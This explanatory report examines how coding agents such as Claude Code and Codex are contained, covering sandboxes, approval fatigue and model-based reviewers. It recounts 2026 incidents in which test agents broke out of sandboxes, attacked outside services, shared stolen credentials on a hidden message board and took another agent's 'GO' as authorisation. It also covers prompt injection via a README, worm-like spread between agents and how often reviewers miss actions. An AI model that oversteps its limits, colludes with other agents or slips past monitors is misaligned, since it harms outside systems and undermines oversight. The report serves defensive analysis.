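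OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's fixes. OpenAI is building more isolated sandboxes and has added network controls so that one compromised service can't open a route to the internet by itself. It now monitors the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or evaluation. Staff have 30 minutes to confirm that an alert of the highest severity is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

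### What carries over to everyday coding agents

To measure what the models could do, the companies ran these tests without many of the safeguards in their products. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to attack anything. It found that the reviewing model in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three incidents Anthropic studied in depth. In a test OpenAI built afterwards, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some cases when they ran with ChatGPT's normal harness and instructions.

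These incidents are therefore not a sound basis for estimating how often a coding agent will attack a stranger's server. The 141,006 runs don't give a rate for security tests either, because Anthropic counted runs in which internet access seemed possible, and some of those may not have had it.

But some of the behaviour began in tasks unrelated to security. In May, during a training run, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task that referred to online files the agent couldn't reach. The agent tried to get them by attacking the package service, but failed. A few days later, another agent left a note in the service asking other agents for a missing file of protein data.

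Neither agent could finish its task with what it had, which often happens to coding agents. Ana's test, for example, can't pass without its settings file. In the July tests, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. This suggests that the limits on a coding agent matter most when it is stuck. Ana can reduce the pressure by telling the agent to stop and report a missing file, but she should still keep the other client's files out of its reach.

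Relying on an everyday model being less capable would also be a mistake. Willison quotes the security researcher Thomas Ptacek, who thinks that a freely available model from 2025, with a suitable harness, could have escaped and broken into systems in most networks. Ptacek was giving an opinion, not reporting a test result.

### Project settings that took effect too early

When a developer opens an unfamiliar project, Claude Code asks whether to trust the folder. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in which Claude Code processed the folder's contents before the developer answered.

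In the most direct case, a project's settings could define a hook, which Claude Code ran during start-up. If Ana had opened a stranger's project to review it, the stranger's command could have run with her permissions. A sandbox around the agent's shell commands wouldn't have stopped it, because Claude Code's hooks run outside that sandbox. Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code wait until the user accepts the folder before reading or running the project's settings. The company learned of the flaws through its disclosure programme and mentions no attack on a real user in its account.

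The security company PromptArmor found a similar flaw in Snowflake's Cortex agent, which ran certain commands without approval because their names were on a list of safe ones, even when they contained other, unsafe commands. Instructions hidden in a project's README could therefore make the agent run an attacker's program. Snowflake has fixed the flaw. Willison doesn't trust such lists and prefers to assume that a command can do anything the operating system allows.

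Containment can also fail after the agent has finished, when a program trusts a file too readily. *The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox. The Command Still Ran* (Miner, 2026) discusses research that Pillar Security published in July. The agent stayed in its sandbox but wrote a file that a trusted program outside later ran. The read-only rules for git hooks and settings in Claude Code and Codex are meant to prevent this.

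### A package cache shared between sandboxes

OpenAI meant most of its agents to work alone, each in its own sandbox. But the sandboxes all used the same package service, and many shared one credential for it. That credential let agents upload files as well as download packages. By mid-May, they were leaving notes for one another in the service, which didn't require exploiting any flaw.

The notes made the later break-ins much easier. Agents used them to share stolen credentials and ways of reaching the internet, and to divide up the work. About 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026).

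Messages also changed what individual agents did. One agent had written that it should not harm real systems and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. Other agents read the board and refused to take part.

In its first repair, on 5 and 6 July, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new jobs, blocked the flaws it knew about, and rebuilt the service, which erased the notes. By 8 July, agents had built another message board in a different part of the service. Fixing the known flaws wasn't enough, because an agent in one sandbox could still leave text where agents in other sandboxes would see it.

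Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, argues in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026) that the same thing could happen outside a laboratory. He compares the notes to a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. In a passage that Willison quotes, he identifies the "two halves of a worm" as a message that hijacks an agent and an agent that carries the message to the next one. Email, Slack or shared documents could replace the package cache. Each agent might stay in its own sandbox while the harm spreads through channels its user deliberately allowed.

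OpenAI's agents may have been unusually prone to this. Many ran the same model on the same set of tests, so they had similar goals and could use one another's discoveries. OpenAI had also trained that model while the first message board existed, so it may have learned to look for one. Agents that belong to different people have less reason to cooperate, but a worm can spread without cooperation if enough agents follow instructions in the text they read. Green cites evidence from OpenAI's alignment researchers that models will pass on self-replicating instructions, but he knew of no case outside a test.

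Whether such a message spreads depends on how many other agents each hijacked agent reaches and what percentage of them obey the message and pass it on. Suppose each hijacked agent reaches 20 others. At 2%, it hijacks an average of 0.4 more, and the spread soon dies out. At 10%, it hijacks an average of two more, and the number of new cases doubles with every round. Training a model to resist injection lowers the percentage, and limiting where agents can write lowers the number they reach.

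Separate sandboxes are still worthwhile because they limit the damage a hijacked agent can do. But Green is right that they don't isolate agents that can write to the same place. If Ana runs one agent for each client and the agents share a package cache, she should give them read-only access to it. She should also check for less obvious connections, such as a shared notes folder or a repository that more than one agent can change.

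### Whether established tools hold better than custom ones

In May 2026, before the summer's disclosures, Anthropic concluded that the established isolation tools in its products (hypervisors, gVisor and seccomp) had held, while the components it built itself had shown flaws. Its main example of a flawed component was Cowork's proxy, which allowed a user's files to be uploaded to Anthropic's own service with an attacker's credential.

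The published cases fit this claim only partly:

| What failed | Who made it | Would a more established tool have prevented the failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's start-up checks | Anthropic | Perhaps, if the whole harness had run in a virtual machine |
| Cowork's original proxy | Anthropic | Probably not, since any proxy that checked only hostnames would have passed the upload |
| Cortex's list of safe commands | Snowflake | An operating-system sandbox around every command would have limited the damage |
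| Network settings for Anthropic's tests | Anthropic and its partner | Only with the right settings |
| OpenAI's package service | JFrog, an outside software company | It was already a third-party product |

The second row weakens Anthropic's best example. The fault was in the rule, which allowed everything on a hostname, and Anthropic could have written the same rule for a proxy that had been in use for twenty years. The fix was also a custom proxy.

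OpenAI's case is harder to classify. The package service was an outside company's product, but it is normally used to distribute software, not to contain hostile programs. OpenAI had in effect made it part of the sandbox's boundary. In the same incident, the agents also took over a customer's sandbox on Modal, a cloud platform. Modal's technology chief said its isolation had not failed, and that the customer had left the sandbox open to anyone on the internet. That fits Anthropic's claim well, although it is Modal's own account.

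Testing also provides direct evidence against relying on a standard tool alone. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Schneier (2026) quotes a tester who found that OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber succeeded often enough to show that an off-the-shelf virtual machine can't contain an agent with strong hacking skills. Established tools also need updates, and Green criticises OpenAI for rebuilding its package server in July without fixing a Linux kernel flaw that had been public for weeks.

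Anthropic's claim is good advice about where to look for flaws first. Ana should use bubblewrap or a well-known virtual machine instead of writing her own, then spend her time checking the settings, mounts and exceptions around it. The claim is much less reliable as a prediction that the established tool itself will contain an agent. Years of attacks by people have exposed many flaws in these tools, which developers then fixed, but a model that searches faster may find some that people missed.

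### Newer models in copies of the incidents

After the incidents, Anthropic built tests that recreate parts of them. One is a capture-the-flag exercise whose only solution lies outside the permitted scope. Other tasks require probing or breaking the sandbox boundary. Of the models tested, Claude Mythos 5 was the most likely to leave its sandbox or act against outsiders.

In the copied exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two later models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

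That is a large improvement, but Anthropic regards Mythos 5 as an outlier, so part of it may reflect an unusually bad starting point.

These figures measure the models' behaviour, not the strength of any sandbox. Anthropic designed the exercise so that a model could succeed only by overstepping, so the figures don't mean that 30% of Ana's sessions would go wrong. Anthropic has also seen an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, search for a user's credentials through low-level access to running processes, which is a more direct concern for her.

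Anthropic is cautious about how far the improvement extends beyond tests. In the simulated copy of the incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. They might be more careful with real systems, but Mythos 5 had mistakenly written that the real internet was simulated.

### Failures missing from the public record

Public reports cover only failures that somebody noticed and chose to disclose. Anthropic looked for its incidents because OpenAI had reported one, and the first two victims it contacted had noticed nothing. Its first search missed the January incident, which emerged only when Anthropic was gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's count of four also excludes an incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported from its own tests of Mythos 5.

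Even when somebody notices a containment failure, the news may not reach the people who can stop it. In late May, an OpenAI team saw some forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. In June, a security alert led other staff to the board, but they advised that the test could continue. The leaders who handled the July outage still didn't know about the board or understand its importance.

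Companies also influence what outsiders can examine. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and the research group Redwood Research to study only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period excluded the first message board and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The three investigators had six days on site. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that, apart from exceptions they mark, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. This is reassuring only about the week they studied.

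Other cases became public late. Techdirt reported in September that OpenAI agents had taken over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board, and that OpenAI had apparently known for months. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents at the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log all such incidents systematically and to have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers.

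These gaps make it impossible to rank the layers by counting published failures. The victim of a break-in at another company may complain, and a researcher who finds a flaw in a popular product can earn recognition or a reward. But an agent that reads the wrong folder on a freelancer's laptop may leave only a line in a log. If Ana's agent had opened the other client's settings file without copying it, she and the client would probably never have known.

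## Approval prompts, the cost of isolation and the pressure to ship

An approval prompt lets Ana stop a mistake before it happens. If the agent had asked to copy the other client's settings file into `shop`, she could have refused. But a prompt only helps if she reads it, and within weeks of releasing Claude Code, Anthropic noticed that people paid less attention to each prompt as the number of prompts grew. It calls this problem approval fatigue.

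### Why approval prompts came first

To add an approval prompt, developers only have to make the harness show Ana a command and wait for her answer before running it. The same code works on macOS, Linux and Windows, and it needs no Seatbelt profiles, namespaces or extra user accounts. Prompts also don't break her tools, because an approved command runs with her normal permissions.

At launch, Claude Code could read files but needed approval to write them, run shell commands or use the network. Anthropic describes this as the "simplest possible defense" and thought it would work because most users were developers, who can read a shell command and often install packages written by strangers.

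### What the approval figures measure

Anthropic's usage data showed that users approved about 93% of prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) gives a newer figure of 97%. The company takes this as a sign that many people approve by reflex.

The approval rate alone can't show whether users review prompts carefully. Most of a coding agent's requests are probably harmless, so even a careful user would approve nearly all of them. Suppose Ana sees 100 prompts, seven of them for commands she doesn't want, and refuses exactly those seven. Another developer who refuses seven of the 100 at random would have the same 93% approval rate.

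An experiment with 1,053 paid testers provides better evidence. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so developers with their own files at stake might refuse more often, but the decline over a session is consistent with approval fatigue.

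Turning on Claude Code's sandbox reduced approval prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use. A developer who would otherwise have seen 50 prompts would see eight, and might read them more carefully. But the figure doesn't measure how many accidents the sandbox prevented. The other 42 prompts may all have been for harmless commands, in which case the sandbox mainly saved the developer time.

Many users get rid of prompts themselves. In June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active terminal users had written a rule approving some shell commands in advance. Anthropic counted 5% who allowed any shell command and another 43% who allowed an interpreter such as Python, which is almost as broad because a Python program can run other commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips permission prompts.

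### How auto mode reviews actions

In March 2026, Anthropic released a preview of auto mode, in which a second model decides whether an action may run. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* presents it as a middle path for people who want to start a large task and walk away.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains which actions the second model reviews. Tools that can't change anything, such as text search, run without review. Edits inside the project, which Ana can check through git, also run without review. The second model reviews the other actions, including most shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

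The reviewer receives only Ana's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to approve an action. It also leaves out tool output, which might contain an attacker's instructions, and scans that output separately for prompt injection.

The review has two steps. A fast check gives a yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model reasons about it more carefully before deciding. Anthropic tested both steps on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and on 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its task. The full review blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions and missed 17% of the overeager ones.

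Suppose an agent issues 10,000 commands, of which 10 are overeager and 9,990 are harmless. At Anthropic's rates, the results would be:

| | Fast check alone | Full review |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless commands blocked | About 849 | About 40 |
| Overeager commands missed | About 0.7 | 1.7 |

The second step avoids about 800 mistaken blocks and lets through one more overeager command. A mistaken block usually does little harm, because Claude learns the reason and tries another way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. A single missed command could do more harm than all 40 mistaken blocks, for example by deleting the only copy of a client's data.

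The 17% figure comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate for similar actions could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%, or between one and three misses in the example. Anthropic found these cases because an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later, so the sample leaves out actions that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, if Ana asked the agent to "clean up the pull request" (a proposed set of code changes), the reviewer might take this as permission to overwrite the branch's history on the server.

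The miss rate also depends on the task, so 17% isn't a general figure. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a test of 128 scenarios involving jobs such as deleting branches and restarting services. Auto mode missed 81% of the risky actions. Of the 253 actions in the test, auto mode's rules let 93 through without sending them to the reviewing model. The exact miss rate should be treated with caution, because the article is a second-hand summary and another Claude model did much of the grading.

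In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the human testers blocked 13.6%. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Later that month, Willison reported that an outside researcher had found a way to defeat it.

When auto mode launched, Willison wrote that he still wanted agents to run by default in a sandbox with fixed limits on files and connections. He noted that auto mode's default rules let the agent install a project's listed packages, so they wouldn't stop a compromised one. Anthropic's engineers largely agree that agents need a sandbox, and describe auto mode as one layer of defence inside it, not a substitute for it. But Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, so a command that auto mode wrongly approves will often run with the user's full permissions.

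### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI released a similar feature for Codex in April 2026, which Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. A separate Codex agent, rather than the user, answers requests to go beyond the sandbox.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The sandbox handled 9,280 of them, and the other 720 would each have interrupted someone under manual approval. The reviewer instead approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer method in four of those seven cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

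| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What the model reviews | Most shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project | Actions that need to go beyond the sandbox's limits |
| What the reviewer sees | The user's messages and the agent's actions | Also the agent's visible messages and relevant tool output |
| Overeager actions missed | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases |
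| After repeated refusals | Asks the user after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | Stops the turn after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |

The two miss rates come from different kinds of test, so they don't show that OpenAI's reviewer is better. Codex does have the advantage that its sandbox still limits every command that doesn't ask for more access. However, as OpenAI's *Auto-review* points out, the reviewer never evaluates actions inside the sandbox, so it wouldn't prevent Codex from deleting half of `shop`.

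### What isolation costs

Sandboxing adds little delay to each command. Unsloth, which makes software for running and training language models, reports that its sandbox adds 50 milliseconds per call on Linux, 110 on macOS and 164 on Windows. Over 200 calls, that adds up to about 10, 22 or 33 seconds, which a developer would hardly notice in a task that takes an hour.

Containers and virtual machines take time to start. According to OpenAI's *Codex changelog*, the median start-up time in Codex cloud was 48 seconds until August 2025, when saved copies of the containers cut it to five seconds. A virtual machine also uses memory. A Windows user, davidellett, in *[BUG] Claude Desktop spawns 1.8 GB Hyper-V VM on every launch*, complained that Claude Desktop started a virtual machine using 1.8 GB even when they only wanted to chat. That would be more than a fifth of the memory on an 8 GB laptop.

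Correct code can fail to build in a sandbox because a dependency is missing. When Codex cloud began running the standard installation commands automatically, test failures in new environments fell by 40%. Small differences from the user's normal environment can also slow programs down. In January 2026, OpenAI fixed a bug that had kept Codex from passing on the environment variables some programs use to find their libraries. The bug had made some programs, notably those that use a graphics processor, more than ten times slower.

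Other tools need a service on the laptop that the sandbox blocks. Anthropic says Docker can't run inside Claude Code's sandbox and suggests running Docker commands outside it. If Ana's test started its database with Docker, following this advice would remove the sandbox's limits from Docker, which can give a command access to the whole laptop.

Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", because each new ability needs configuring. Each problem has an easy solution that grants far more access than the task needs:

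| Problem | Tempting shortcut | Narrower solution |
|---|---|---|
| Commands feel slow | Turn the sandbox off | Measure the delay first, since the model's own response time may be the cause |
| A new sandbox takes too long to start | Reuse one sandbox for several clients | Start each task from a clean saved copy |
| A package is missing | Permit the whole internet | Install the package before the agent starts |
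| A tool can't write to its cache | Turn off all the file limits | Make that one folder writable |
| The test needs Docker | Run every Docker command outside the sandbox | Use a microVM with its own Docker Engine |
| Codex's Windows set-up fails | Choose Full Access | Use the weaker Windows sandbox or WSL2 |

Claude Code has offered the fourth shortcut as a single setting since July 2026. Ishikawa (2026) tried it that month in *Claude Code v2.1.215 to v2.1.216 Major Updates*.

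Trębacz and colleagues saw such shortcuts inside OpenAI, where a sizable minority of users let Codex run any command beginning with `python` outside the sandbox. OpenAI recommends narrower rules, such as one that permits only a particular test command. Such a rule is better, but the test command still runs whatever code the project contains. It would be safer for Ana to find out why the test fails in the sandbox and grant only the access it lacks.

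Supporting three operating systems makes more work, mainly for the developers, because each system needs its own sandbox, tests and repairs. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI fixed two ways a user's settings or programs could weaken Codex's sandbox on Linux, according to WindowsForum's *Codex CLI 0.162.0 Hardens Linux Sandbox and Fixes Windows PowerShell Issues* (2026). The same update included several repairs for Windows.

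### When Claude Code and Codex gained their sandboxes

Anthropic released Claude Code as a preview in February 2025. OpenAI released Codex CLI, the terminal version of Codex, on 16 April. That day, Willison (2025) wrote in *openai/codex* that it looked like OpenAI's version of Claude Code.

| Date | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Preview release with approval prompts | |
| 16 April 2025 | | First release, with a sandbox on macOS only |
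| By 9 May 2025 | | Landlock code for Linux in the project |
| October 2025 | Optional sandbox on macOS and Linux | Optional early version for Windows |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | | Stronger Windows sandbox |
| 4 March 2026 | | Desktop app for Windows, with the sandbox included |
| December 2026 | Still no sandbox on native Windows | Sandboxes on all three systems |

According to OpenAI's early instructions, Codex used Seatbelt on Macs and blocked the network by default. It had no default sandbox on Linux, so OpenAI recommended a Docker container with a firewall script that allowed connections only to OpenAI's API. Windows users had to run Codex in WSL2.

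The dates for the Landlock code and the first Windows sandbox come from *Agent IDE*, a public copy of Codex's source code and its history. They show when the code entered the project, which may be slightly before users received it. *Codex on Windows* (Vaughan, 2026) gives the date of the desktop app.

As of December 2026, Anthropic had not released a Windows sandbox for Claude Code. In February, Blockchain News summarised a post by Boris Cherny of Anthropic as saying that it was coming soon, and in May, Anthropic's documentation listed it as planned.

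Codex launched with a Mac sandbox, while Claude Code went about eight months without one. The delay wasn't due to a missing operating system feature, because macOS already included the Seatbelt sandbox.

### Codex on Windows before its sandbox

When Wiesen joined OpenAI in September 2025, Codex had no sandbox of its own for Windows. Windows users had to either approve nearly every command, including those that only read files, or choose Full Access, which let every command run without restrictions.

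Suppose Ana had used Windows then, and the repair took 60 commands. She would have had to answer nearly 60 prompts and judge the last as carefully as the first. Full Access would have let her leave Codex to work unattended, but any command could have read her SSH keys and sent them anywhere. Each setting carried its own risk, and the inconvenience of prompts made the more dangerous one attractive.

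WSL2 was a third option for some people because Codex already had a Linux sandbox, but it didn't suit projects that depended on Windows tools. OpenAI's *Windows* also warns that WSL2 can be slow with files stored on the Windows side, and recommends moving the project into the Linux system.

OpenAI could have withheld the native Windows version until it had a sandbox. That would have protected people who chose Full Access but denied the tool to people who used the approval prompts carefully. Without figures for how many people chose each setting and what went wrong, it is hard to tell whether waiting would have been better.

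OpenAI added the sandbox in stages, starting with an optional version in October 2025 and following with a stronger design within a few months. The stronger design requires user accounts and firewall rules that some companies don't let employees create. On laptops at those companies, which may have some of the most sensitive code, Codex falls back to the weaker design.

Waiting for Microsoft would probably have taken much longer. OpenAI's developers added an option to use MXC, an official Windows sandbox, only in September 2026, according to Navigara's record of changes to Codex. The option is off by default. Unsloth says MXC comes with Windows 11 from version 24H2.

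### Early release and late isolation

Releasing early lets people do useful work sooner, a benefit that Anthropic expects to grow as agents become more capable.

Releasing a tool also reveals problems that are difficult to predict. Anthropic learned about approval fatigue from real use. It also found that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users but interrupt the agent more often. They seem to supervise the whole task instead of each step. Outsiders reported the flaws in Claude Code's start-up checks after its release.

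A company can learn some of this from internal use, without exposing customers. The 52 overeager actions used to test auto mode came from use by Anthropic's own employees. Internal use reveals less about people with other habits, tools and levels of skill, but it could have shown that an agent sometimes deletes the wrong branch.

Adding isolation after a tool's release leaves early users exposed, and the habits they form in the meantime make the change harder. By June 2026, the percentage of Claude Code users with their own rules for approving shell commands was growing by about five points every five weeks. Auto mode has to set aside the broadest of these rules because they would let commands skip the reviewer. Turning on a sandbox by default could also break projects that work today, which may be one reason Claude Code's is still optional 14 months after its release.

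Claude Cowork, by contrast, ran in a virtual machine from its first version, so users never came to depend on unrestricted commands. When Anthropic later moved the agent loop out of the virtual machine, commands still ran inside it, so users kept most of the protection.

Early release is easiest to defend when the missing protection takes time to build and users can judge the risk. Codex on Windows partly meets those conditions. Claude Code's eight months without a Mac sandbox are harder to defend, because Codex showed in April 2025 that Seatbelt could sandbox a coding agent.

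### Whether a sandbox speeds up the work

The trade-off would largely disappear if a sandbox made agents faster as well as safer. Anthropic claimed both benefits when it introduced Claude Code's sandbox, arguing that an agent with fixed limits can work without stopping for approval.

OpenAI's figures for 10,000 actions only partly support this. The sandbox let 93% of the actions run without approval, but the other 7% would still have stopped the agent. A session of 100 actions would have about seven interruptions, so Ana couldn't leave for the afternoon. With auto-review added, the agent would stop about once in 33 such sessions. OpenAI describes the figures as illustrative, and other companies' projects may need more exceptions.

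Users can also tell the harness to refuse any action that would need approval. Claude Code gained a setting for this in November 2026, according to Anthropic's release notes. The agent then never waits for approval, but it may not be able to finish its task. Agents in the tests by Zhu and colleagues completed less of their legitimate work without network access.

Removing interruptions doesn't necessarily mean that more work gets finished. Anthropic says auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans produce about 25% more pull requests, but that figure is about auto mode, not the sandbox, and the teams that adopted it may already have been more active. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer at the payroll company Gusto says that jobs now run unattended and that work across several repositories no longer stalls on requests for folder access. The benefit is plausible,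 but the evidence is one customer's account in the seller's own publicity.

Unattended work also needs a boundary around the whole agent, as Anthropic advises, because Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands.

The claim holds for Ana's repair. She can install the packages first, turn off the network and run the whole agent in a microVM with a copy of `shop`. Nothing in the task should then need her approval, and a few minutes of preparation could save her an hour of answering prompts. The claim holds less well for an agent that manages cloud machines, because each new service the agent needs would require another exception.

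### Commercial motives

OpenAI has been open about its commercial interest in Windows. When it released the Codex desktop app for Windows in March 2026, a representative called Codex "the only coding agent with a first-class Windows experience", according to *OpenAI Releases Codex App for Windows*. The company cited a survey in which nearly half of developers used Windows at work. The Decoder reported that more than 500,000 developers had joined the waiting list.

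The companies also say that interruptions slow their customers down. Trębacz and colleagues write that a team of agents can't stop every few minutes to ask for permission, and give this as a reason for auto-review, along with the security risks of approval fatigue. Anthropic stopped charging Claude Code subscribers for the extra text that auto mode's reviewer processes, which removed one reason to turn auto mode off.

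Competition may have led either company to release an agent before its sandbox was ready, but this is only an inference. The timing fits, since Codex appeared about two months after Claude Code. But neither Wiesen nor Anthropic's account of Claude Code's launch mentions a rival's schedule. Wiesen gives a technical reason for the gap on Windows, and Anthropic's account emphasises the expertise of Claude Code's users.

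Commercial pressure can also favour isolation. OpenAI included the sandbox in its Windows app despite the long waiting list, and companies that buy agents for their staff may insist on one. But customers are likely to reject a sandbox that keeps breaking their builds. As OpenAI's researchers wrote about a model that reviews code, a system that is "slow, noisy, or cumbersome will be bypassed".
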